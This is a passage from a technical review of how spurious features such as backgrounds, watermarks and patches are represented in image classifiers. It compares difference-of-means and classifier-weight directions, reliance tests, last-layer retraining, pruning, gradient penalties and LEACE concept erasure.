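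The main evidence for the hypothesis is that linear probes work well on the later layers of many networks. This doesn't show that red has a single direction, because a probe could detect red even if red changed the activations for fire engines and cars differently. A more direct check is to subtract the mean activations of non-red images from those of red images, once among fire engines and once among other subjects. If red has a single direction, the two vectors agree. For each unit, any difference between them is that unit's interaction. For example, unit C, which responds only to red fire engines, contributes 2 to the fire-engine vector and 0 to the other.

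Even when the check succeeds for red, representing colour as a whole takes more than one direction. Hues form a circle, so a single line can't place red, yellow, green and blue with each next to both of its neighbours.

### Classifier weights and the difference of means

There are two common ways to compute a direction from labelled images. One is to train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the property from those of images without it. The classifier's weights form a vector perpendicular to the flat boundary between the two classes, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 as the concept activation vector. The other way is to take the difference of means, which is the average activation of images with the property minus the average of those without it.

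The two can point in quite different directions. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of brain measurements. The example works equally well for two units in an image network, with red as the property. The mean activations are (1.5, 0) for red images and (−1.5, 0) for the others, so only unit 1 responds to red. Within each group, the variance is 1.02 for unit 1 and 0.15 for unit 2, and their covariance is −0.30. The covariance might be negative because something unrelated to red, such as the lighting, raises one activation while lowering the other.

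For bell-shaped groups with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations with and without the property. Here μ₁ − μ₀ is (3, 0), and the weights come out proportional to (1, 2). Unit 2 gets twice the weight of unit 1, although it doesn't respond to red at all.

| Direction | Gap between group means | Spread within a group | Gap in spreads | Correlation with red |
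|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 alone (1, 0) | 3 | 1.01 | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Unit 2 alone (0, 1) | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Classifier weights (1, 2) | 3 | 0.65 | 4.6 | 0.92 |

The weight on unit 2 cancels noise. When the lighting raises unit 1's activation, unit 2's tends to fall, so adding twice unit 2's activation removes much of the fluctuation and leaves the gap of 3 unchanged. (The 0.04 in the table is chance variation in a sample.) The weights don't establish that unit 2 is a colour unit, because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, non-zero weights on two channels only show that at least one of them carries the signal.

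They call the direction in which the measurements change with the property a "pattern", and the weights that extract the property from the measurements a "filter". The difference of means is a pattern, and the classifier's weights are a filter. The two coincide if the noise is independent between units and equally strong in all of them, which is unlikely in a trained network. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the activations turns it into a pattern. In the example, this turns (1, 2) into a multiple of (1, 0).

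*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applied the distinction to image classifiers. It defines the pattern by regressing each unit's activation on the label, instead of predicting the label from the activations. The slope is the covariance of activation and label divided by the variance of the label. If a share q of the images has the property, the covariance is q(1 − q) times the difference of means and the variance is q(1 − q), so the slope equals the difference of means. Multiplying one unit's activations by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the pattern by 1,000 but divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic classifier by 1,000.

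### Detection and removal

A filter is better for detecting a property. In the example, a threshold halfway between the groups misclassifies about 7% of images when it uses unit 1 alone, and about 1% when it uses the classifier's weights.

The pattern is the better direction to remove. Removing a direction means subtracting the component along it from each image's activations. Removing the pattern (1, 0) eliminates the gap between the group means, while removing the filter (1, 2) leaves a gap of (2.4, −1.2), 89% as long as the original. A new classifier trained on the activations left after removing the filter would still tell red from non-red images with an error rate of about 10%.

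Pahde and colleagues tested how closely the difference of means and the classifier's weights each match the real change in activations. They made versions of images with and without a property they controlled: timestamps printed on skin-lesion photographs, extra brightness in hand X-rays, or body parts of computer-drawn birds. They took the difference in activations between the versions as the true direction. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the classifier's weights were, although the classifier separated the images better. The result is partly due to the test's design, because the true direction is itself defined as a difference in activations. However, that difference is also the change that removing the confound has to undo.

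Results from correcting classifiers mostly favour the pattern too. Fel and colleagues trained classifiers on Waterbirds with a penalty for relying on the background direction. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with the weights of a logistic classifier fitted to the same balanced images. They also tried a whole family of directions, each of which maximises

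R²(v) · V(v)^γ,

where R²(v) is the squared correlation between the background and the activations read along v, and V(v) is the variance of those readings. With γ = 0 the result is the least-squares filter, with γ = 1 it is the difference of means, and as γ grows it approaches the main axis of variation in the activations. The filter did worst, at 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy then rose quickly, stayed level for γ between 1 and 2, and fell again. The difference of means is therefore a good choice here, though several nearby directions do as well.

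Pahde and colleagues also used penalties, but their results were less consistent. With a ResNet-18 and test images that all carried a timestamp, the pattern gave 73% accuracy and the best filter gave 60%. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 84% without correction to 76% with the pattern. For extra brightness in X-rays, the best filter did better than the pattern, with 74% accuracy compared with 67%.

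A sparse autoencoder has both a filter and a pattern for each latent. Fel and colleagues explain that the encoder weights act as the filter, because they compute the latent from the activations, while the decoder vector acts as the pattern, because it maps the latent back to activations. This supports using encoder weights to detect a feature and decoder vectors to remove it, so the dispute over which of the two contains "the feature" may partly be about different uses.

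### How the sample contaminates the direction

Neither method can isolate the property the labels are meant to mark. If most red images show fire engines, images with and without red also differ in how often they show fire engines, and the "red" direction includes part of that difference.

Suppose that showing a fire engine adds a vector e to the activations, and that being red adds a vector k. Let q1 be the share of fire engines among red images and q0 their share among the others. Then

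plain "red" direction = k + (q1 − q0) e.

This is the earlier formula for the plain class difference with object and colour swapped. The amount of contamination depends on the dataset. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those with land backgrounds, so the plain "water" direction contains 83% of the bird vector. In the ISIC training set, all of the images with a coloured patch show benign lesions, compared with 80% of those without one, so the plain "patch" direction contains only 20% of the difference between benign and malignant lesions.

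In the earlier mix of images, half show fire engines, and 95% of those and 5% of the rest are red. The plain "red" direction is therefore k + 0.9e, and the plain "fire engine" direction is e + 0.9k. If e and k are equally long and at right angles, these two directions nearly coincide, with a cosine of 0.99. Even a correlation of 0.3 between the properties would give a cosine of 0.55.

Removing the contaminated "red" direction would still leave about two thirds of the colour vector's length, and it would also shorten the object vector by about a quarter.

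Classifier weights can be less contaminated, because the classifier cancels whatever interferes with detecting red, including the presence of a fire engine. How well this works depends on the noise. With e and k of length 1 and a noise spread of 0.1 in every direction, the ratio of e to k in the weights is 0.16 instead of 0.9. With a spread of 0.5, it is 0.76. In either case, converting the weights into a pattern restores the full contamination.

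### Comparing within one class

Delzer and Bender advise computing the direction only from images of one class, such as benign lesions with and without a patch, because otherwise the direction mixes the confound with the features that define the class. They give this advice for both classifier weights and differences of means. The approach relies on both sets of images being otherwise typical of the class, which fails if, for example, most of the non-red fire engines are on runways.

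The method also needs enough images with and without the confound within the class. In Waterbirds, the rarer background appears in 185 landbird images but only 55 waterbird images. If the background shifts each of ResNet-50's 2,048 activations by 0.3 standard deviations, and the noise is independent between units, the direction estimated from the landbirds would have a cosine of about 0.97 with the true direction, compared with about 0.91 for the waterbirds. The method can't be used when the object and confound always occur together, because no class then contains both kinds of image.

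A direction computed from one class may also be wrong for the other, for example if a patch changes the activations differently next to a malignant lesion. Where all four groups exist, averaging the two within-class differences gives the colour effect of the balanced contrast for every unit at once. When the groups are the same size, this average equals the plain difference of means, which Fel and colleagues used to find their chest-drain direction from 600 balanced X-rays.

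### Pairs that differ only in the confound

Comparing images of the same bird on different backgrounds controls for more than the bird's class. To compute their background direction for Waterbirds, Fel and colleagues took the 64 birds they had placed on both water and land, averaged the differences in activations between the two versions, and scaled the result to length 1. They needed no bird labels, because each difference was between two images of the same bird. The pairs also let them find the direction even though land and water perfectly predicted the kind of bird among their 2,066 training birds.

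If the bird and the background make separate contributions that add together in the activations, subtracting one image from another of the same bird on a different background cancels everything about the bird, including its size, pose and plumage. Estimating the difference between backgrounds therefore takes fewer images with pairs. When the activations for the two images in a pair have a correlation of 0.75, for instance, 64 pairs estimate the difference as precisely as 256 unpaired images with each background.

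Someone has to make the pairs, which is easy for birds that are already cut out but harder for a chest drain or the colour of a fire engine. The average difference also includes all traces of the editing, although subtracting the average effect of a harmless edit would remove some of these traces.

Differences within pairs can also help when a confound needs several directions. For the chest X-rays, Fel and colleagues paired different patients who had the same diagnosis but differed in the suspected confound. They took the average difference as the first direction, then added the perpendicular directions along which the individual differences varied most. This produced the sets of eight directions that worked better than one. Because each pair showed two different patients, some of the added directions may represent anatomy rather than drains.

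### Forcing directions to be orthogonal

Sometimes a dataset has labels for many properties but no pairs and few images of the rare combinations. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, report that attributes like these get similar directions. They start from differences of means and adjust all of them together by minimising

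fitting error + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The rows of C are the directions. When each has length 1, the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines of the angles between them. The second term is zero when every pair of directions is orthogonal.

The adjustment made the directions nearly or completely orthogonal within 300 rounds of training, and the average AUROC for detecting the attributes fell only slightly. Among individual attributes, "pale skin" gained the most, "young" lost the most and "black hair" stayed about the same. When the adjustment started from random directions instead, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 gave good orthogonality and a slightly higher average AUROC than no adjustment, while much larger values caused a sharp drop.

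Erogullari and colleagues use these AUROC figures as a proxy for how correct a direction is, but AUROC measures how well the direction detects a concept, and a contaminated direction can detect it well. If most people with neckties are men, a "necktie" direction that includes beards may detect neckties better on CelebA than a pure one. A drop in AUROC could therefore mean that the adjustment removed contamination or damaged the direction.

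Their tests of adding and removing properties are more informative. With an image generator, adding the original "necktie" direction to a face also produced a moustache and glasses, while the orthogonal version added the tie with much less of either. To test removal, they put a timestamp on 40% of the images labelled "blond" and on 0.5% of the others. They also put a white box on 50% of the images with a timestamp and on 10% of those without, so the original "timestamp" direction should include about 40% of the box's effect and some of the effect of blond hair. Removing this direction from a hair-colour classifier helped slightly on images with timestamps but clearly reduced accuracy on clean images. Removing the orthogonal version worked well on both. Blond hair was among the attributes they had separated from the timestamp, which probably explains much of the benefit.

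In the fire-engine example, the plain "red" and "fire engine" directions are only 6° apart. Turning each of them 42° away from the other makes them orthogonal and recovers k and e exactly, but only because k and e were orthogonal, equally long and equally mixed to begin with. Keeping "red" fixed and turning only "fire engine" would leave both wrong by 42°. The result also depends on the small difference between the two plain directions, which comes entirely from the minority groups. If every fire engine were red and nothing else was, the two directions would be the same, and requiring orthogonality would not determine which way to turn them.

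### Properties that share visual parts

Erogullari and colleagues argue that a layer has enough room for orthogonal directions because it has far more units than there are attributes. That makes orthogonality possible, but doesn't show that the network represents the attributes that way. For example, a unit that responds to hair around the mouth should respond to both beards and moustaches, however well balanced the sample is.

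Suppose that a beard activates facial-hair units and beard units equally, and that a moustache activates the same facial-hair units and its own moustache units equally. The true directions then have a cosine of 0.5. Making them orthogonal turns each by 15°, which introduces an error into both. The new "beard" direction has a negative component on the moustache units, so adding a beard along it would also weaken a moustache.

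Orthogonality is more plausible for beards and neckties, which share no visible parts, although a network could still represent both partly through units that respond to men in general. Photographs with balanced combinations of beard and tie, or pairs that differ in only one of them, would help to test this. If the two directions are orthogonal when estimated from such images, their similarity in CelebA came from the sample. If they still overlap, the overlap is probably part of how the network represents beards and ties.

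Real overlap between the confound and the object also limits what removal can achieve. Delzer and Bender note that subtracting a confound's direction preserves performance on clean images only if that direction is roughly orthogonal to the features that define the object, which may not be the case, especially with small datasets. If the true vectors for red and for fire engines had a cosine of 0.5, removing even a perfectly estimated "red" direction would shorten the fire-engine vector by 13%.

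## Does the model use the features that the comparison finds?

A group contrast compares a unit's activations across images without using the model's answer, so even a large colour effect doesn't show whether colour changes that answer. If the final layer gives the colour unit B a weight of zero, B's activation still indicates which images are red but doesn't affect the label.

A confound is readable if someone can predict it from the activations, and the model relies on it if the output changes when the confound changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these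 representations predict how people categorise the object.

A model's activations can also encode the intended object even when the model doesn't use it to classify images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a 0 or 1 in the top half and another digit or a garment in the bottom half. The bottom half defined the label. When the top digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks relied on that digit and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. But a logistic regression fitted to the same networks' activations on balanced groups recovered the bottom half with high accuracy.

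### Four tests of reliance

- Ablation sets a unit's activation to zero, or to its average, and recomputes the output.
- A swap gives an image the confound value of another image. If v is the confound's direction, scaled to length 1, and z and z̃ are the two images' activations, the new activations are z − ⟨z, v⟩v + ⟨z̃, v⟩v.
- The gradient test measures how fast the output s changes as the activations move along v, which is ⟨∇s(z), v⟩. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced this measure for concept directions.
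- An image test changes the confound in the picture and runs the whole network again.

The score for a label is s = w·z + b, where z is the next-to-last layer's activations. The gradient along v is w·v, and swapping the component of z along v for that of z̃ changes the score by (w·v)(⟨z̃, v⟩ − ⟨z, v⟩). If the activations vary along v, both tests show no reliance only when w·v = 0.

The tests can disagree in earlier layers. Suppose a later layer turns a redness value r into min(r, 1), and r is 2 for red images and 0 for the rest. The gradient is zero on red images because small changes to r don't affect the output, but swapping in a value of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

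The results of both tests also depend on which direction is used. Pahde and colleagues show that sensitivity scores can be arbitrary when the direction is the weights of a classifier trained to detect the concept. In the earlier example with two units, red changed only unit 1, but the best classifier had weights (1, 2). An output of 2z₁ − z₂ depends on red, but its gradient along (1, 2) is zero. Its gradient along the difference of means, (1, 0), is 2, which is correct.

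Ablation can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose the score for "fire engine" is A − 0.1B:

| | Red fire engine | Other fire engine | Red, no fire engine | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with B set to zero | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The original score doesn't depend on colour, because B cancels A's slight response to red. Ablating B makes the score depend on colour and changes it for three of the four groups, which could be mistaken for evidence that the original model relies on colour. Computing the balanced contrast on the output before and after ablation is therefore better than checking only whether the output changed.

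Changing the image avoids having to choose a unit or direction, but it can't show where in the network the confound acts. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell dogs from cats after adding a watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The networks' AUROC was 0.92 on test images with the same mix, but 0.79 when half of each class had the watermark. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class had an AUROC of 0.89 on both test sets.

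Heatmaps did not show this difference. All five methods that Clark and colleagues tried highlighted the watermark strongly, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained at least 45% of the variation in how much the heatmaps highlighted that area, while its role in training explained at most 3%.

### Readable in one layer, used in another

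Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with swaps inside a vision transformer that counts black squares and rectangles. They made pairs of images that differed by one or more objects, then copied activations from one image to the other at one position in one layer. Unlike the swap above, this replaces the whole activation vector at that position.

In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the position of a single object with over 90% accuracy, but copying that position's activations did not change the answer. The network's answer comes from a separate summary position, which had apparently already collected the necessary information. Probes could also read the count from the summary position by the middle layers, but copying its activations changed the answer only in the final layers.

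The reverse happened at object positions in the middle layers. Probes recovered the count poorly there, but copying an object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. Both images contained that object. The copied activations may have contained information that a linear probe can't recover, or partial results that later layers combine. A weak contrast between groups in a middle layer is therefore not good evidence that the model doesn't use a feature.

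### A new last layer on balanced groups

Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, freezes a trained network and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. The activations stay the same, so any improvement comes from using them differently. Le and colleagues applied it to two networks and computed the average neuron spurious score, the share of a neuron's heatmap that falls on the confound:

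| Network and data | Worst group before | Worst group after | Last-layer weights set to zero | Spurious score before | Spurious score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 37% | 71% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 52% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 16% | 76% | 89% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 37% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Refitting the last layer can't change the heatmap for any single neuron's activation, so the average can change only if some neurons lose their connection to the output. The average hardly changed, so the neurons that the regression discarded were not mainly those that focus on the confound. Le and colleagues conclude that the method makes the model use the confound less by changing how neurons combine, without removing what the network learned about it.

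Higher worst-group accuracy doesn't prove the first half of that conclusion, because balanced groups also balance the classes. Most ISIC training images are benign, so a last layer fitted to equal classes will call more lesions malignant, whatever it does with patches. The accuracies of all four groups help to separate the two effects. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, report them for a ResNet-50:

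| Group | Original | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between backgrounds shrank from 13 to 4 percentage points for landbirds and from 24 to 3 for waterbirds. Accuracy rose for landbirds on water, whereas a general shift towards predicting "waterbird" would have lowered it. This is good evidence that the new layer relied less on the background.

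The ISIC results look different. Patches barely affected the original network's accuracy on malignant lesions, so the rise from 64.4% to 85.8% for those without a patch looks mostly like a shift towards predicting "malignant". After retraining, a patch raised accuracy in both classes, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. A model that simply linked patches with benign lesions would do worse on malignant lesions with a patch. The malignant lesions had only inserted patches, in both the retraining images and the test set, so the new layer may have learned that a real patch means "benign" and an inserted one means "malignant".

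Similar caution applies to the ResNet-18 on ISIC. In the pruning experiment described earlier, fitting a new last layer improved its worst-group accuracy but widened the accuracy gap between malignant lesions with and without a patch from 20 points to 24. The rise to 71% with deep feature reweighting may therefore also come partly from a shift towards predicting "malignant", which would fit the fall in average accuracy from 85% to 79%.

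The benefit depends on the images used for refitting. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out images were as imbalanced as the training set. In balanced images, the confound doesn't predict the label, so a regression fitted to them relies on it less.

### Pruning the whole network

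Changing only the last layer leaves neurons that respond to both object and confound intact. In their 2023 study, Le and colleagues found that the new layer had dropped 96% of the weights on ISIC but kept some neurons that focused on the lesion when it was alone and on the patch when there was one. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, therefore developed PruSC, which removes connections throughout the network and needs no group labels:

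1. Sort the training images into eight clusters by their next-to-last-layer activations. These clusters tend to follow confounds. In a network trained to recognise blond hair, each consisted almost entirely of men or of women.
2. Draw a subset with equal numbers from each class, including the images whose class is rare in their cluster.
3. Freeze all the weights, and give each weight a trainable number πᵢ that controls how likely it is to stay.
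4. Train these numbers to minimise L_CE + α Σ πᵢ + β L_con. The first term is the classification error and the second charges for each weight kept. The third pulls together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images from the same cluster.
5. Delete the weights that the resulting mask excludes, and briefly fine-tune the rest.

On ISIC, PruSC raised ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy from 37% to 73%, about as much as deep feature reweighting did, but it also lowered the average spurious score from 0.40 to 0.18. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same worst-group accuracy with very different neurons. The lower score suggests that the remaining neurons respond less to patches, but heatmaps can miss such responses. Training a new classifier to detect patches from the pruned network's activations would directly test whether the activations still contain that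 information.

Changing the whole network seems to matter more on ISIC than on Waterbirds. With a ResNet-50, PruSC reached 75.1% on the worst ISIC group, compared with 48.8% for a new last layer fitted to the same cluster-based subset and 77.7% for one fitted with true group labels. On Waterbirds, PruSC reached 82.5%, while the last layer fitted with true group labels reached 91.5%.

Pruning can also remove useful information. In another test on ISIC, Le and colleagues trained a mask without any benign images that had patches, so the remaining network had no need to represent patches. Accuracy on malignant lesions became similar with a patch (45%) and without one (49%). But accuracy without a patch had fallen from 57%, which suggests that the deleted connections had also helped to identify malignant lesions. Some of the loss could come from pruning in general, which a mask trained on all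 the groups would help to measure.

### Penalising reliance under perfect correlation

Penalising reliance on the confound can help even when the object and confound always occur together in training. Let o = ±1 stand for the kind of bird and c = ±1 for the background, and let the score be s = a·o + b·c. When o always equals c, the score is (a + b)·o, so the training loss depends only on a + b. A classifier that uses only the bird then fits as well as one that uses only the background, but a penalty on b² favours the one that uses the bird.

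Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, used this idea to correct trained networks. While fine-tuning, they added the squared gradient along the confound's direction, ⟨∇s(z), v⟩², to the loss. They froze every layer up to the one where they had measured this direction so that it stayed valid.

Fel and colleagues tested a family of such penalties on a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird matched in every training image. They trained all layers of DINOv2. The total loss was the classification loss plus λ times the average of ν², where ν is a measure of reliance such as the gradient or the effect of a swap. Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy on the worst group, and the penalties reached 93% to 97.7%. Each test group had 128 images, so an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The improvement is far larger than that, but the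 ranking of the penalties is less certain.

The missing information came from the 64 birds pictured on both backgrounds, which gave the background direction without any bird labels. Half of these 128 images showed combinations that never occurred in training, and someone had to know that the background was the confound to make them. In the training images alone, the background and bird directions are the same, so penalising reliance on that direction would penalise (a + b)², which the classifier needs to give the right answer.

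Fel and colleagues also had a validation set of 256 labelled birds, each shown on both backgrounds. In their chest X-ray experiment, they chose all the settings by worst-group accuracy on a balanced validation set. If they did the same for the birds, they got further outside information from those labels.

When every layer is trained, the network can avoid the penalty by representing the background along a different direction. This happened when Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction fixed, so they recomputed it from the paired images every 100 training steps. In an experiment with updates every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95% after the first update and stayed there. With 5,000 steps between updates, the network's reliance on the background grew back before the next update.

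The penalties differed in whether the background could still be read from the activations. With the plain gradient penalty, the original direction still detected it almost perfectly, so the model still had the information but had stopped using it. Another penalty multiplies the gradient by the image's value along the direction, ⟨∇s(z), v⟩⟨z, v⟩. This product is zero if the output ignores the background or if the activations no longer vary with it, and training led to the second outcome. When Fel and colleagues instead froze DINOv2 and trained only the classifier on top, every penalty reached at least 94%, and the background stayed as readable as before because the activations could not change.

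### An attention head that looks at text

Hospitals often stamp text in the corner of an X-ray, and a classifier could use it to infer where the image came from instead of using the lungs. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched the 144 attention heads of ViT-Base/16 for signs of this. In the first X-ray they examined, one head in layer 8 put 34.6% of its attention on a single text-covered square. An even spread over the 196 squares would give each 0.5%.

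That image was an extreme case. In 123 of 200 X-rays, the head gave more than twice as much attention to the top-left corner as to the centre, but in those images each corner square received only 1.6% of its attention on average. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then replaced the corner with realistic-looking tissue. The head's attention to the lungs increased by 52% on average in the 123 images and hardly changed in the others. This is good evidence that something in the corner, probably the text, draws the head's attention. The experiment doesn't test whether the head affects a diagnosis.

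To test this, they switched off the same head in two classifiers trained on chest X-rays. The predicted label changed for 5.0% of the 200 images in the first classifier and 0.5% in the second. The effect did not differ significantly between the 123 images and the other 77 in either classifier (p = 0.340 and 0.435). In the first classifier, the label changed for 4.9% of the 123 images and 5.2% of the other 77. The difference between those rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small effect of the text.

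Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information and compensate for the loss. This can happen, for example, when two heads both detect the text and a later layer uses the larger of their signals, so that switching off either one changes nothing. To test their explanation, they switched off three heads at once. About 10% of the labels changed, but again no more often in the 123 images than in the others (p = 0.532). They take this to mean that still more heads carry the information, but a classifier that ignores the text would give the same result. They had also chosen the two additional heads for their concentrated attention, which doesn't show that those heads respond to text.

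The simpler explanation is that the classifiers don't use what this head finds. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, which can't have learned that text on an X-ray predicts a disease. The head may just respond to small areas of high contrast. After they fine-tuned the network on 200 X-rays, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images. They attribute this to the text being useful for diagnosis, but a brief fine-tuning on so few images might have left the head much the same. Attention also measures only where a head takes information from. If the head takes little information from the text, or later layers don't use that information, even 34.6% attention could have no effect on the answer.

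The edited X-rays could help decide between the explanations. Muhumuza and Kalenzi used them to measure the head's attention, but the two classifiers could also diagnose each X-ray with and without its text. If removing the text changed the diagnoses but switching off the heads did not, other parts of the network must carry the information. If removing the text did not change the diagnoses, the classifiers would not be relying on it, so other heads could not be preserving that reliance.

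## What is left of the confound after decorrelation?

Switching off one attention head may have no effect if other parts of the network carry the same information. A decorrelation filter instead acts on a whole layer, either dropping every unit that correlates with the confound or removing the part of the activations from which a linear classifier could predict it. Each kind of filter has an exact mathematical guarantee, but neither guarantee means that the confound is gone. The residual confound is whatever remains, including any confound that nobody labeled.

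### Two kinds of filter

A threshold filter computes the Pearson correlation between each unit's activation and the confound label, and drops the units whose correlation exceeds a limit such as 0.25 in absolute value. On the images used to compute the correlations, each remaining unit is within the limit, but a combination of those units may still exceed it.

Linear erasure keeps all the units but changes their activations. An early version, iterated projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the confound, removes the direction of its weights from the activations, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. It can need many rounds because classifier weights are a filter, not a pattern. In Haufe and colleagues' example with two units, removing the direction of the weights (1, 2) left 89% of the gap between red and non-red images.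 A second round would remove the only remaining direction, erasing everything the two units carried.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, introduced a method that needs only one step. For a confound that is either present or absent, it replaces the activations x with

x′ = x − δ · [w · (x − μ)] / (w · δ),

where μ is the average activation, δ is the difference of means, and w = Σ⁻¹δ gives the weights of the least-squares classifier. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE therefore measures the confound with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. In the two-unit example, δ points along (1, 0) and w along (1, 2). If both activations are measured from their averages, unit 1 changes from z₁ to z₁ − (z₁ + 2z₂) = −2z₂, and unit 2 stays the same. Unit 1 loses its response to red but keeps the fluctuation that it shares with unit 2.

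On the images used to compute it, LEACE gives images with and without the confound exactly the same mean activations. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to every unit having zero correlation with the confound, and also to no linear predictor of the confound having a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. Equal means rule out a better linear predictor because, with a convex loss, replacing each image's activations with the mean of its group can't increase the predictor's average loss. If the group means are equal, the predictor then receives the same input for every image and can only make a constant guess.

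LEACE also makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, of any linear method with this guarantee. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove information about 18 parts of speech from one layer of the language model BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterated projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

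LEACE's smaller change matters less if someone then fits a new last layer. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that two erasers that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions once a linear classifier is refitted without a penalty on its weights. In that case, LEACE is no better than projecting out the difference of means.

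### Many weak units

Weak responses to colour can add up to a strong one, as in the earlier example of 100 units. If each of the 100 has a correlation of 0.2 with colour and their activations otherwise vary independently, all of them pass a threshold of 0.25. For n units like this with correlation r, the correlation between their average and colour is

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²),

which here is 0.90.

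A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. If 1,600 units each have a correlation of only 0.05 with colour, their average has a correlation of 0.89 with it, and ResNet-50's next-to-last layer has 2,048 units. In a sample of 600 images, a threshold of 0.05 would also discard about 22% of the units unrelated to colour, because their correlations would exceed it by chance.

The example depends on the noise being independent across units. If the noise in every pair of units has a correlation of 0.1, the correlation between the average and colour falls to 0.53. A linear classifier might still do better by using other units to cancel the shared noise.

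Whether a threshold filter works also depends on whether the confound has its own units in the network. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested this on Waterbirds with a similar filter based on heatmaps. They ranked a ResNet-50's neurons by how much more each depended on the bird's pixels than on the background. A linear classifier reached 67.7% accuracy on the worst group using only the top 100 neurons, compared with 60.2% using all of them. They then randomly rotated the activation space, which preserves all the information but mixes every neuron with the others. After the same ranking, the top 300 rotated neurons gave only 55.8%. With DINOv2, keeping only the top neurons lowered accuracy even without a rotation.

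LEACE treats all units together, so it also covers the 100 weak units. However, its guarantee is exact only for the images used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the activations of four image models for 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA. A linear classifier trained to detect the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting images, as guaranteed. On photographs of other people, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55.

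### Traces that a linear classifier misses

Imagine two units whose activations are always 1 or −1. On red images they have the same sign, and on other images they have opposite signs. If each unit is 1 as often as −1 within each group, it averages zero on both red and non-red images. Neither unit correlates with colour, so a threshold filter keeps both, and LEACE leaves them unchanged. But their product is 1 for every red image and −1 for every other image.

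A network can easily recover this information. Suppose one unit in the next layer computes u₁ + u₂, another computes −u₁ − u₂, and both then replace negative values with zero. Their outputs sum to 2 for red images and 0 for the rest, so colour is linearly readable again.

Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at a middle layer of an image model trained on Waterbirds and found that information about the background remained. A newly fitted linear classifier detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. The groups had equal mean activations, but their activations varied around those means in different ways. Within two layers, linear classifiers could detect the background again.

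In that experiment, the whole network could adapt to the eraser during training, which may have strengthened the trace. But a trace can remain without adaptation. He and colleagues did not retrain their four image models, and nonlinear classifiers still detected the erased attributes with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90.

Even when the means are equal, a linear classifier's answers can depend on colour, because the guarantee covers only average scores and losses. A classifier that answers "fire engine" whenever u₁ + u₂ is above 1 would give that answer for half of the red images and none of the others, although the average score is zero in both groups. Fitting a new last layer wouldn't normally produce such a classifier from these two units, but an existing last layer might already work this way.

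Nonlinear traces of the confound are much harder to remove than linear ones. Belrose and colleagues note that methods designed to block one type of nonlinear classifier haven't worked well against others. They conjecture that blocking all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

### Units that respond to object and colour together

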